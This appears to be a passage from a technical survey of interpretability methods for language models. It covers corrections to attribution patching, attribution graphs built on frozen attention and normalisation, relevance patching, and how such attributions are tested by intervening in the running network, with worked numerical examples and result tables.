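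The sample has to represent the components that the shift will correct. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the pilot measurements by taking the median error of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates and applying it to the rest. This raised the error in eight of nine settings. In Gemma-2-9B, the error was 1.9 times as high as with no shift on the John and Mary task and 1.8 times as high on verb agreement. Neurons with large estimates evidently have different errors from the thousands with small ones.

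Whether the shift saves time depends on how much accuracy a researcher needs. Bringing the average relative error in Gemma-2-9B below 1% on the John and Mary task took 2,416 measurements and 16.4 seconds per layer with patching alone, compared with 2.1 seconds with Guided-AP. On verb agreement, patching 32 neurons was enough and took 0.4 seconds, while Guided-AP took 1.3 seconds. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target because its fixed budget left an error of 1.2%.

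### Corrections learned from earlier prompts

A researcher who studies many prompts for the same task can learn a separate correction for each component. Zhang and colleagues did this for the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On each of 50 calibration prompts, they patched the 32 heads with the largest estimates, for a total of 1,600 measurements. They then averaged each head's observed errors and added the result to that head's average estimate over 100 new prompts. They left the estimates for unmeasured heads unchanged.

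On factual completion, correcting the averages reduced their error by 75% to 79% in both models, without any measurements on the new prompts. The baseline here is easier to beat than the one for single prompts, which also used exact measurements. Still, the calibration measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads, so those heads must have accounted for most of the error.

Learning the errors also worked better than using the same measurements directly as estimates of the average effects, which produced 6 to 15 times as much error. Suppose a head's effect is 0.2 on one prompt and 1.0 on another, while its estimates are 0.1 and 0.9. Measuring the effect on either prompt shows that the estimate is 0.1 too low, but neither effect is close to the average of 0.6.

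A correction can also make an average worse. It helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. If the true error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 halves it, but a correction of 0.25 raises it to 0.15. On the John and Mary task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Guided-AP increased the error of the averages by 52%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that selection bias could explain this failure, because they measured each head only on prompts where its estimate was among the largest. If a head's estimates are too high on those prompts and too low on the rest, the learned correction can have the wrong sign. Measuring each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid this bias. On verb agreement, they found no clear gain from correcting the averages.

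Calibration also takes time, so it is worthwhile only in long analyses. Where the correction helped, the projected minimum length was between about 500 and 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, using the same compute to patch the largest estimates gave lower error in every setting.

Calibration data can also help a researcher choose which heads to patch on new prompts. This requires the expected size of each head's error but not its sign. If a head's estimate is 0.5 too high on half the prompts and 0.5 too low on the others, its average error is zero, but its estimate is always worth checking because it is off by 0.5 on every prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a separate model that predicts the size of the error from the head's identity and the size of its estimate.

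The table compares the learned choice with patching the heads that have the largest estimates, at the same total compute for a projected analysis of 10,000 prompts. Negative numbers mean that the learned choice increased the error.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, 16 heads per prompt (%) | Qwen3-8B, 128 heads (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, 16 heads (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, 128 heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 12 | 7 | −29 | 12 |
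| Factual completion | −20 | 2 | −18 | −2 |
| Verb agreement | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

With 16 heads checked per prompt, the learned choice increases the error on factual completion in both models, even though errors on that task recur from prompt to prompt. The heads with the largest estimates also have the largest errors on this task, so ranking heads by estimate size finds them without calibration.

A variant called ProbeCal learns from curvature instead of exact measurements. It gives each head's activation change a random sign before computing a joint Hessian-vector product, so that interactions between heads cancel on average. With 128 heads per prompt, ProbeCal reduced the error on factual completion by 31% to 35% relative to patching the largest estimates, but with 16 it increased the error. For average effects on that task, it reduced the error by 46%, less than Guided-AP did. However,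 it improved the John and Mary averages in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that Guided-AP had made worse, perhaps because it covers every head on every calibration prompt and so avoids the selection bias.

Both ways of learning which heads to patch must be used on even more prompts than correcting averages before they break even. At the smallest budget, in the cases where learning helped at all, the projected break-even point was between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts. In projections for 1,000 prompts, Zhang and colleagues found no setting in which a learned choice was significantly better than patching the heads with the largest estimates.

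## What freezing attention and normalisation does to an attribution

Most of the corrections so far start from the network's true gradient. Attribution graphs use a different gradient, which treats attention weights and normalisation denominators as constants. Each edge is then an exact share of a feature's input on one prompt, but the graph omits every effect that works by changing attention or normalisation. Holding such quantities constant can also help an estimate predict the effect of a large patch, and relevance patching uses this.

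### Building the local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLP layers with these reconstructions gives a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of test prompts.

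That match is too loose for studying a particular prompt, so they build a local replacement model for each one:

1. Run the original model and save its attention weights, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs.
2. Compute the active features and subtract the transcoder's reconstruction of each MLP output from the real output.
3. Add each difference back as a constant error term.
4. Use the saved attention weights and denominators instead of recomputing them.

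Every activation and logit in the local replacement model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. The error terms can be substantial. The largest transcoders had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An error term feeds later features but has no inputs of its own, so a researcher can't trace anything back through it. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, which hid the origin of the features behind the model's refusal.

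The path from one feature to the next now consists of additions and multiplications by constants. The edge from feature s to feature t still has the weight A = aₛ × w, where aₛ is the activation of s and

w = Σ dₛᵀ J eₜ.

Here dₛ is the vector that s writes at a given layer, and eₜ is the vector that t uses to read the stream. The sum runs over the layers at which s writes before t reads. J describes how a change in the stream at s's position and layer reaches t's position and layer. Ameisen and colleagues compute J with a backward pass that stops the gradient at MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators.

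J sums over all paths through attention heads and along the stream. A step along the stream leaves a vector unchanged, while a step through a head multiplies it by the attention weight and by the head's fixed value and output matrices. Suppose s has an activation of 2, and two heads carry its output to the position of t with attention weights of 0.5 and 0.2. If the fixed matrices and vectors contribute factors of 0.8 and 1.5, then w = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7, and the edge weight is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4.

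### What the exact sum proves

A feature's incoming edges, including those from token embeddings and error terms, add up exactly to its pre-activation, apart from constant biases. The graph therefore correctly describes how the feature's inputs added up on this run, given the saved attention weights and normalisation denominators.

An exact sum does not prove that the edges predict what happens after a change. In the product ab with a = 2 and b = 3, treating b as a constant attributes the whole 6 to a, while treating a as a constant attributes it all to b. Both decompositions are exact. An attention head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, so freezing the weights gives all the credit to whatever determined the values.

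Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges further away. This comparison overstates the frozen model's accuracy for small changes, because a frozen model can have the wrong slope even at the starting point. A first-order Taylor estimate has the correct slope there, so for a smooth function its error shrinks with the square of the change. In the product example with b frozen, lowering b by 0.01 lowers the product by 0.02, but the frozen model predicts no change. Its error shrinks only in proportion to the change, so it misses the whole effect however small the change is.

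They also acknowledge that a transcoder may compute the same output as the MLP by a different mechanism. Freezing would leave out effects of attention and normalisation even if the transcoder were perfect.

### What a fixed denominator leaves out

A normalisation step divides a vector by its length, apart from constant factors. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher removes the first entry, the length falls to 4 and the normalised second entry rises from 0.8 to 1.0. A frozen model keeps dividing by 5, so the second entry stays at 0.8. The edges from the first entry therefore omit the fact that it reduced the second.

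The discrepancy is much larger when a researcher amplifies a component. Multiplying the first entry by 10 gives (30, 4), which has a length of about 30.3. The real first output is 0.99, and no single output can exceed 1, but the frozen model still divides by 5 and predicts 6. It also leaves the second output at 0.8, but the real one falls to 0.13.

Models may use normalisation to discard old information. The length of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially across the layers of many models, and Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture that later layers suppress earlier information by writing new information at a larger scale. Suppose an early layer writes a vector of length 5 and a later layer adds a perpendicular one of length 12. The total length is now 13, so after normalisation to unit length, a feature that reads only the early direction receives 5/13, or 0.38, instead of 1.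 The later layer's edge to that feature is still zero, because the attribution treats the normalisation denominator as fixed.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error from freezing the last normalisation step in GPT-2 small. They computed each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream, then compared this with the usual shortcut, which keeps the original denominator. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. The discrepancy was zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation denominators.

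The 49% figure applies to a single logit and may overstate the problem for logit differences. Suppose the correct logit is 20, a head contributes 0.2 of it, and removing the head shortens the stream enough to scale every logit up by 1%. The correct logit becomes 19.8 × 1.01, or almost exactly 20, so the real direct effect is close to zero, while the frozen estimate is 0.2. But if the wrong answer has a logit of 17, to which the head contributes nothing, the difference falls from 3 to 2.83. The frozen estimate of 0.2 is then only 16% too large, because the rescaling changes a small difference less than it changes a large logit.

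### What fixed attention leaves out

A feature can affect the output by changing an attention weight without supplying the information that the head copies. Suppose a head places a weight of 0.9 on a name and raises that name's logit by 5 for each unit of weight. A feature at the name's position adds 4 to the attention score but nothing to the relevant part of the value vector. Removing the feature reduces the weight to 0.14 and the head's contribution to the logit from 4.5 to 0.7. The frozen model keeps the weight at 0.9, so it predicts no change.

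Ameisen and colleagues show how much this can matter with a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the earlier mention to the "Sally" output, so it shows that the model copied the name. It doesn't show why the model attended to that name, which depends on the "Aunt" before it.

The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but omits the step that identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs are essentially useless in many such cases. Even in the acronym example, where the graph is informative, it shows the word "National" having little influence on the output. They suspect that the word contributes mainly through attention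 patterns.

### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap. Its method relies on an attention score being a product of the residual streams at two positions. The score is xᵀWy, where x is the stream at the query position, y is the stream at the key position, and W combines the head's query and key matrices.

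A sparse autoencoder writes each stream as a sum of features, a bias and an error term. Multiplying out the two sums gives

xᵀWy = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) + bias and error terms,

where fᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, and gⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the key position. Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one pair of features. If the model normalises the stream first, Kamath and colleagues replace that step with a linear approximation.

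Each term has to stay assigned to a pair of features because neither feature produces it alone. Suppose query feature P contributes 3 to the score with key feature K and 1 with another key feature, while K contributes 2 with another query feature. Removing P lowers the score by 4, and removing K lowers it by 5. Removing both lowers it by 6 rather than 9, because the 3 from their shared pair is counted in both of the single removals.

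A researcher also needs to know which heads produced an edge in the graph. Kamath and colleagues calculate a head's share as

aₛaₜ(vₜᵀOVvₛ) × p,

where p is the attention weight, V and O are the head's value and output matrices, and aₛ, aₜ, vₛ and vₜ are the activations and directions of the two features. They can't easily do this in the original graphs, because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore place sparse autoencoders on the stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one. The price is that edges through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so they can again depend heavily on the particular prompt.

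For the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads respond to names in general and to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had already carried the aunt-or-uncle information from "Aunt" to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues selected 3% to 10% of the model's heads and removed the aunt-or-uncle features only when computing those heads' attention scores. The model then suggested generic aunt names instead of repeating Sally. When they held attention fixed in all the other heads, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads, so other heads had probably been compensating.

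The decomposition explains scores before the softmax, and a high score does not guarantee a high attention weight. If a pair of features adds 3 to the score at one position and similar pairs add 3 at every other position, the weights don't change. Kamath and colleagues can compute contributions at the competing positions, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Error terms also remain a problem. For the question about World War II, they found that the heads responded to features marking the correct answer, but error terms hid much of how the model had computed those features.

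ACC++, a method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), goes further by attributing the attention weight itself. It splits the output of every earlier component into the separate directions that a head uses to compute its scores, then estimates each part's effect on the attention weight with integrated gradients. It removes the parts with the largest estimates one by one, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

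Franco and colleagues' earlier method used a linear stand-in for attention and produced much larger circuits. With the new method, the average number of components on the John and Mary task fell from 688 to 87 in Gemma-2-2B and from 205 to 85 in GPT-2 small. They attribute the extra components partly to the linear stand-in, but the new method also defines its candidates more narrowly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of computing the softmax exactly. The removal test establishes what caused a head to attend to a position, but doesn't measure how much the final output depends on it. Removing some of the selected parts from the running model often changed task performance measurably.

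### Relevance patching

Freezing has a different purpose in relevance patching, or RelP, which Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced in *RelP* (2025). The method keeps the form of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

Δ ≈ ρ · δ.

RelP takes its coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The technique works backwards through the layers, applying a rule at each step that is meant to keep the sum of the shares the same at every layer. RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

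| Step in the network | RelP rule |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the denominator constant |
| GELU or SiLU activation function | Write the output as the input times a gate, and hold the gate constant |
| Multiplication by fixed weights | Use the ordinary gradient |
| Product of two branches in an MLP layer | Halve the gradient through each branch |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant (listed but not used in the experiments) |

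GELU and SiLU are smooth variants of ReLU that multiply the input by a gate between 0 and 1. The halving rule applies to the Qwen and Gemma models, whose MLP layers multiply two branches, but not to GPT-2 or Pythia. Jafari and colleagues left the attention gradient unchanged in every model, so their results are not evidence for freezing attention.

The test of RelP used 100 prompt pairs from the John and Mary task, with the logit difference as the metric. The second prompt in each pair swaps the two names. The table gives the Pearson correlation with measured effects for the plain gradient estimate and for RelP.

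| Model | MLP outputs: plain | MLP outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: plain | Attention outputs: RelP | Residual stream: plain | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
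| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons; the exception is attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The largest gain is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, where the plain estimates are almost uncorrelated with the measured effects. Agreement is weakest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where RelP's estimates account for less than 40% of the variation in measured effects for every type of component.

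These figures are Pearson correlations, so they don't reflect the scale of the estimates and can depend heavily on a few components with large effects. In GPT-2 small, Nanda had found poor estimates for the first MLP layer and good ones for the later layers. RelP's estimates for the first MLP layer are much better, which may account for much of the rise from 0.195 to 0.992.

### Why a less exact slope can predict a large change better

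The true gradient gives the best linear prediction for a very small change. But a patch between prompts can be large, and in that case a slope that is wrong at the starting point may be closer to the average slope over the whole change.

GELU multiplies an input x by a gate Φ(x), so holding the gate constant gives a slope of Φ(x). This is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point on the curve. Multiplying this slope by the change in x therefore gives the exact effect of setting x to zero, whatever the shape of the curve in between.

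| Input to GELU, before → after | True change in output | True gradient | Constant gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 0.9 | −0.107 | −0.108 | −0.084 |
| 1 → 0 | −0.84 | −1.08 | −0.84 |
| 1 → −1 | −1.00 | −2.17 | −1.68 |
| −2 → 0 | +0.05 | −0.17 | +0.05 |
| −2 → 2 | +2.00 | −0.34 | +0.09 |

The true gradient is more accurate for the small change in the first row, but it overshoots in the next two. At −2 it predicts the wrong sign, because GELU dips slightly below zero before it rises. In the last row both estimates miss nearly all of the change, because the gate opens only after the input has moved.

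Normalisation gives the true gradient a more serious weakness. Multiplying a vector x by a constant doesn't change its normalised version n, so the true derivative, (I − nnᵀ) / ‖x‖, discards the part of a change that lies along x. The frozen derivative is I / ‖x‖. If a patch changes the direction of the vector but not its length, the frozen version predicts the new output exactly.

| Vector, before → after | True change in output | True gradient | Constant denominator |
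|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) → (2.9, 4) | (−0.013, +0.010) | (−0.013, +0.010) | (−0.020, 0) |
| (3, 4) → (5, 0) | (+0.40, −0.80) | (+0.64, −0.48) | (+0.40, −0.80) |
| (3, 4) → (−3, −4) | (−1.20, −1.60) | (0, 0) | (−1.20, −1.60) |
| (3, 4) → (30, 4) | (+0.39, −0.67) | (+3.46, −2.59) | (+5.40, 0) |

In the third row, the patch reverses the vector and the true gradient predicts no effect. If the residual stream has a similar length on two closely matched prompts, patching it between them resembles the second and third rows more than the fourth. This could explain why RelP does consistently better on the residual stream. The output of one attention head is usually a small part of the stream, so patching it is more like the first row, where freezing makes the estimate worse. Edin and colleagues' GIM method, which also freezes normalisation and halves gradients, usually predicted the effects of the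 most important single heads less accurately than the plain gradient did.

Jafari and colleagues justify the normalisation rule on the grounds that it preserves the total. Multiplying each entry of a vector by its true gradient gives contributions that sum to zero for each normalised output, whereas holding the denominator constant makes them sum to the output itself. Preserving the total makes RelP a sensible way to divide up an output, but it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, just as the exact sum in an attribution graph doesn't.

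There is also evidence that normalisation is not the main source of error in attribution patching. When Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation denominators from GPT-2 models, attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. The models had been fine-tuned, which may have changed other parts of the computation. But the finding suggests that much of RelP's advantage in GPT-2 could come from its rule for activation functions. Jafari and colleagues' correlations are for all the rules together, so they can't separate the effect of this rule from that of the normalisation rule.

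### Relevance patching with frozen attention

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) also calls its method RelP, but does freeze attention. It used this version to find the MLP neurons that Llama-3.1-8B needs for verb agreement, ranking neurons on 300 prompt pairs per task, keeping the top ones and setting the rest to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved the behaviour almost completely, and ablating them nearly eliminated it. RelP produced better circuits than integrated gradients with ten backward passes in almost every setting, but not for sparse autoencoder features on the residual stream.

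Arora and colleagues ran these tests in the original model, where attention and normalisation could change when neurons were removed. The rankings were therefore useful even though they were calculated with both frozen. The tests removed many neurons together, so they don't show how accurately RelP predicts the effect of removing one. A method that freezes attention would have more difficulty with a task that depends mainly on where the model attends, such as the multiple-choice question.

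*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compares two attribution rankings of individual neurons in Pythia-1B. The first method freezes attention and normalisation, and also blocks the gradient through all other MLP layers when scoring a neuron. The second is integrated gradients. The two top-50 lists share 44 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit are in the top 35 of both. Agreement between two attribution methods can't reveal errors that they share.

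Results for one version of RelP may not hold for another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* follows Arora and colleagues' rules but takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) freezes normalisation and uses the ordinary gradient through attention. A feature that acts only by changing attention weights scores zero when those weights are frozen, but the ordinary gradient can detect it unless the softmax is saturated.

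## Testing frozen-model attributions in the running network

An attribution graph is exact for the frozen model it describes, but only interventions in the original network can show whether it describes that network too. In published tests, a feature's influence in the graph predicts fairly well which ablations will matter, but the predicted effect sizes become unreliable a few layers after the intervention. The most detailed tests on language models also hold attention fixed in the original network, so they can't show how much less accurate the predictions become when attention changes in response to the intervention.

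### Three causes of a wrong prediction

Suppose feature s contributes 0.8 to the pre-activation of feature t, which is 1.5. The threshold of t is 1, and each unit of its activation raises the metric by 3. According to the edge weights, removing s lowers t by 0.8 and the metric by 2.4. The measured effect could differ for three reasons:

- The pre-activation of t falls to 0.7, which is below its threshold. It loses its whole activation of 1.5, and the metric falls by 4.5.
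- Removing s makes an attention head look at a different token, which adds 0.6 to the input of t. Its activation then falls by only 0.2 and the metric by 0.6. A change in a normalisation denominator could have a similar effect.
- The transcoder computes its output by a different route from the MLP layer it replaces. If the real layer's output changes only a fifth as much as the transcoder's, the metric falls by 0.48.

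A transcoder can match an MLP layer on all its training data and still respond differently to an intervention. Suppose the layer computes the absolute value of x, but x is positive throughout the training data. A single ReLU feature then reproduces the layer's output exactly on that data. If an intervention changes x from 1 to −1, the layer's output stays at 1, but the feature's activation drops to zero.

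A researcher could separate the three causes by calculating the effect of the same intervention in four ways. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Calculation | Change in the metric | What is new in this row |
|---|---|---|
| Edge weights, with every active feature treated as linear | −2.4 | – |
| Local replacement model | −4.5 | Features can cross their thresholds |
| Original network, attention and normalisation fixed | −3.0 | The real MLP layers take the place of the transcoder |
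| Original network, everything free | −2.5 | Attention and normalisation respond |

Here the edge weights come within 0.1 of the final effect, but only because much larger errors cancel. Published tests usually compare just two of these calculations, so they can detect an error but not identify its cause.

### Constrained and iterative patching

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing a feature's effect in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as expected from the graph. The original model has no transcoder features, so they make these changes by editing its MLP outputs. To multiply a feature's activation a by a factor M, they add (M − 1)a times the feature's decoder vector to the MLP output. A factor of 0 ablates the feature, and a factor of −1 reverses its sign.

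A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers, and editing them all during an ordinary forward pass could count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the output of layer 2 and 1 to the output of layer 3, and layer 3 of the original model produces its 1 only in response to layer 2's output. Subtracting 1 at layer 2 then also lowers the output of layer 3 by 1. If the researcher subtracts another 1 at layer 3, the total change is −3 instead of −2.

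Constrained patching prevents this:

1. Run the original model and save its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers and edit the saved MLP outputs in that range to reflect the feature's new activation.
3. Hold those outputs at their edited values and let the model recompute the later MLP layers.

Nothing inside the range can respond to the edit. If the range ends at layer 5, the edit may change the input to a feature in layer 3, but that feature can't pass the change on through the MLP outputs of layers 3 to 5.

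The result therefore depends on where the range ends. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" promote "DAG" mostly through other features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off as the end of the range approached layer 13, then shrink as the range began to cover those other features. For each group of features in this case study, they used the range that suppressed the answer most, which favours large effects.

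Iterative patching lets features within the range respond by recomputing them layer by layer with the transcoder. It then passes the resulting residual stream to the original model at the end of the range. This includes knock-on effects, but errors build up as the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph because it limits indirect effects. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option. Two researchers who suppress the same feature can therefore get different results if one changes the default.

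Constrained patching can reveal errors caused by thresholds or by the transcoder, because real MLP layers compute everything after the range, but it doesn't distinguish between them. With iterative patching, the transcoder computes the features inside the range, so a mismatch with the real MLP layers can show up only after the range.

The feature experiments of Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns at their values from the unperturbed run, as the attribution graph does. Agreement between the experiments and the graph is therefore no evidence about what would happen if attention changed in response to the intervention. Normalisation can presumably still change after the patched layers, since Ameisen and colleagues mention fixing only attention.

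Fixing attention also makes direct edges almost certain to pass the test. The experiment changes the stream along the same vectors used to compute the edge weight, and the change reaches the target feature through the same fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that agreement is guaranteed if the patched range ends at the target feature's layer. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a token. Suppressing A will lower B even if the graph describes the network poorly, so only the effects on C and the token are informative.

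### Steering features past zero

Setting a feature to zero often doesn't noticeably change a model's prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values. When they switched on a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often gave it a much higher activation than it normally has. In the acronym example, a factor of −1 on the feature that promotes an A in the second position had only a minor effect on "DAG", while a factor of −5 had a visible effect.

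Multiplying a feature's activation a by −1 changes it by −2a, twice as much as ablation does. Multiplying it by −5 changes it by −6a, so an experiment that produces an effect only at −5 has made a change six times as large as removing the feature.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their experiments capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features play the roles suggested by the graph. Constrained patching has to stop editing at some layer, so it can miss part of what a feature does. Several features may also share one role. The group that promotes an A has one feature, while a similar group for D has six.

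The need for strong steering doesn't by itself show that the graph overestimates the sizes of effects. Suppose the correct token leads by 4 logits and a feature contributes 2.5 of that lead. Ablating the feature leaves a lead of 1.5, so the model's top answer stays the same. Multiplying the feature's activation by −1 removes 5 logits and changes the answer. A linear model would give both results. The graph would overestimate the effect if ablation reduced the lead by only 0.5, which can be checked by comparing the predicted change with the measured one.

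The case studies mostly check whether effects have the predicted sign. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse, because they usually perturb several features together and report the layer range with the largest effect. Strong steering also makes the test less relevant to ordinary prompts. A transcoder feature's activation can't be negative, so multiplying it by a negative factor puts the network in a state that the transcoder can't represent. A larger change is also more likely to push later features across their thresholds. A successful experiment with a factor of −5 is therefore much better evidence for the sign of an effect than for the predicted effect of ablation.

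### Suppressing digits in 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has separate pathways for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. On the last-digit pathway, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that combination of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. On the size pathway, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The two pathways combine to give 95.

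Ameisen and colleagues set groups of these features to the negative of their values. Suppressing the features for a final 6 or a final 9 weakened the whole last-digit pathway but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size had the opposite effect. These results support the claim that the pathways are largely separate.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model confidently answered 98. Keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to itself for the last digit would give this answer, since 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. They therefore advise caution with such numerical interpretations.

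Both answers keep the 9 in the tens place, as expected from the graph. The graph is much less useful for predicting which last digit will replace the 5, because it contains only features that were active on the original prompt, and the features that promote 8 or 1 after the intervention may not be among them. Suppressing the feature for the combination of 6 and 9 also spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, with no clear alternative.

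### Influence scores and ablation

A more systematic test uses every feature in a graph instead of a few chosen groups. Ameisen and colleagues summarise the connection between two nodes with an influence score. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence matrix is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

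Each entry adds up the strengths of all paths between two nodes, where a path's strength is the product of its scaled edges. If s supplies half the input to m, and m supplies 40% of the input to t, the path from s through m to t has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If s also supplies 10% of the input to t directly, its total influence on t is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

The scores were tested against the model's output by ablating every feature on 20 prompts and measuring the KL divergence between the output probabilities with and without the ablation. A feature's influence on the output correlated best with this divergence, followed by the weight of its direct edge to the output and then the size of its activation. Indirect paths in the graph therefore contain real information about the network.

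This test doesn't check whether the predicted effects are the right size. It uses a Pearson correlation between logarithms, which would still be 1 if every effect were proportional to the square root of the influence score. KL divergence is also never negative, so the test can't show whether a feature promotes or suppresses the answer.

The Spearman correlation of 0.72 between features comes from the same kind of experiment. For each ablation, the patched range covered the feature's own layer and the next two. In plots for three prompts, few pairs of features had a high influence score but no effect, or a low score but a large effect. However, because attention is fixed, later features inside the patched range respond almost exactly as their direct edges predict, so some of the agreement was almost guaranteed.

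The influence score also discards information that the frozen model contains, which can lower the correlation. Suppose a ReLU feature receives +5 from one input and −4 from another, so its activation is 1. The inputs' influence scores are 0.56 and 0.44. Removing the positive input lowers the activation to 0, a 100% change, while removing the negative input raises it to 5, a 400% change. The scores rank the inputs in the wrong order even though the frozen model would predict both effects correctly.

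A correlation below 1 can reflect the scoring method, thresholds, the transcoder or normalisation. Ameisen and colleagues also mention that inactive components might become active and dampen an ablation's effect. Attention never changes, so it can't contribute to the discrepancy.

### The same perturbation in both models

Comparing the local replacement model with the original avoids the problems of the influence score. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models at one token position and compared the resulting changes in activations at every later layer. They used three kinds of perturbation: a random direction, the direction that a feature reads, and a change to an earlier feature. They consider the last closest to what happens on real prompts.

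Features in the replacement model could switch on or off, so it avoided the linear graph's errors at thresholds. Attention was fixed in both models. The remaining differences could come from the transcoder's route or from normalisation, which the replacement model holds constant.

One layer after the intervention, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity measures agreement in direction, and 1 is perfect. Assuming that the squared error is divided by the squared length of the true change, the two measures are related by

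error = r² − 2rc + 1,

where c is the cosine similarity and r is the length of the predicted change divided by the length of the true one. Predicting no change gives an error of 1. With c = 0.8, the lowest possible error is 0.36, so an error of 0.4 is mostly due to direction. For a single perturbation with these values, the predicted change would be either the right length or 0.6 times the right length.

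Agreement gets worse with each layer, more in the size of the change than in its direction. Under the formula, if the cosine similarity falls to 0.6 but the predicted length is still correct, the error is 0.8, slightly better than predicting no change. If the cosine similarity is still 0.6 but the predicted change is three times too long, the error is 6.4.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that much of the error in predicted effect sizes comes from the fixed normalisation denominators, which can't dampen a perturbation that increases the norm of the residual stream. This is plausible, but they don't separate the effect of fixing the denominators from that of transcoder errors. Fixing the denominators in the original model as well would separate the two.

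Larger transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs more accurately, but they did not predict the effects of interventions better. Their predictions appeared slightly less accurate in direction and had larger errors in size after several layers. Per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to only one layer, gave similar results for direction. Their squared error was lower one layer after the intervention, but in the largest versions the errors then grew slightly faster.

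These results seem hard to reconcile with the successful case studies, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the explanation may be that a case study counts as a success if the expected features rise or fall, even if the prediction has the wrong size and a considerable error in direction.

### A test with attention free in an image model

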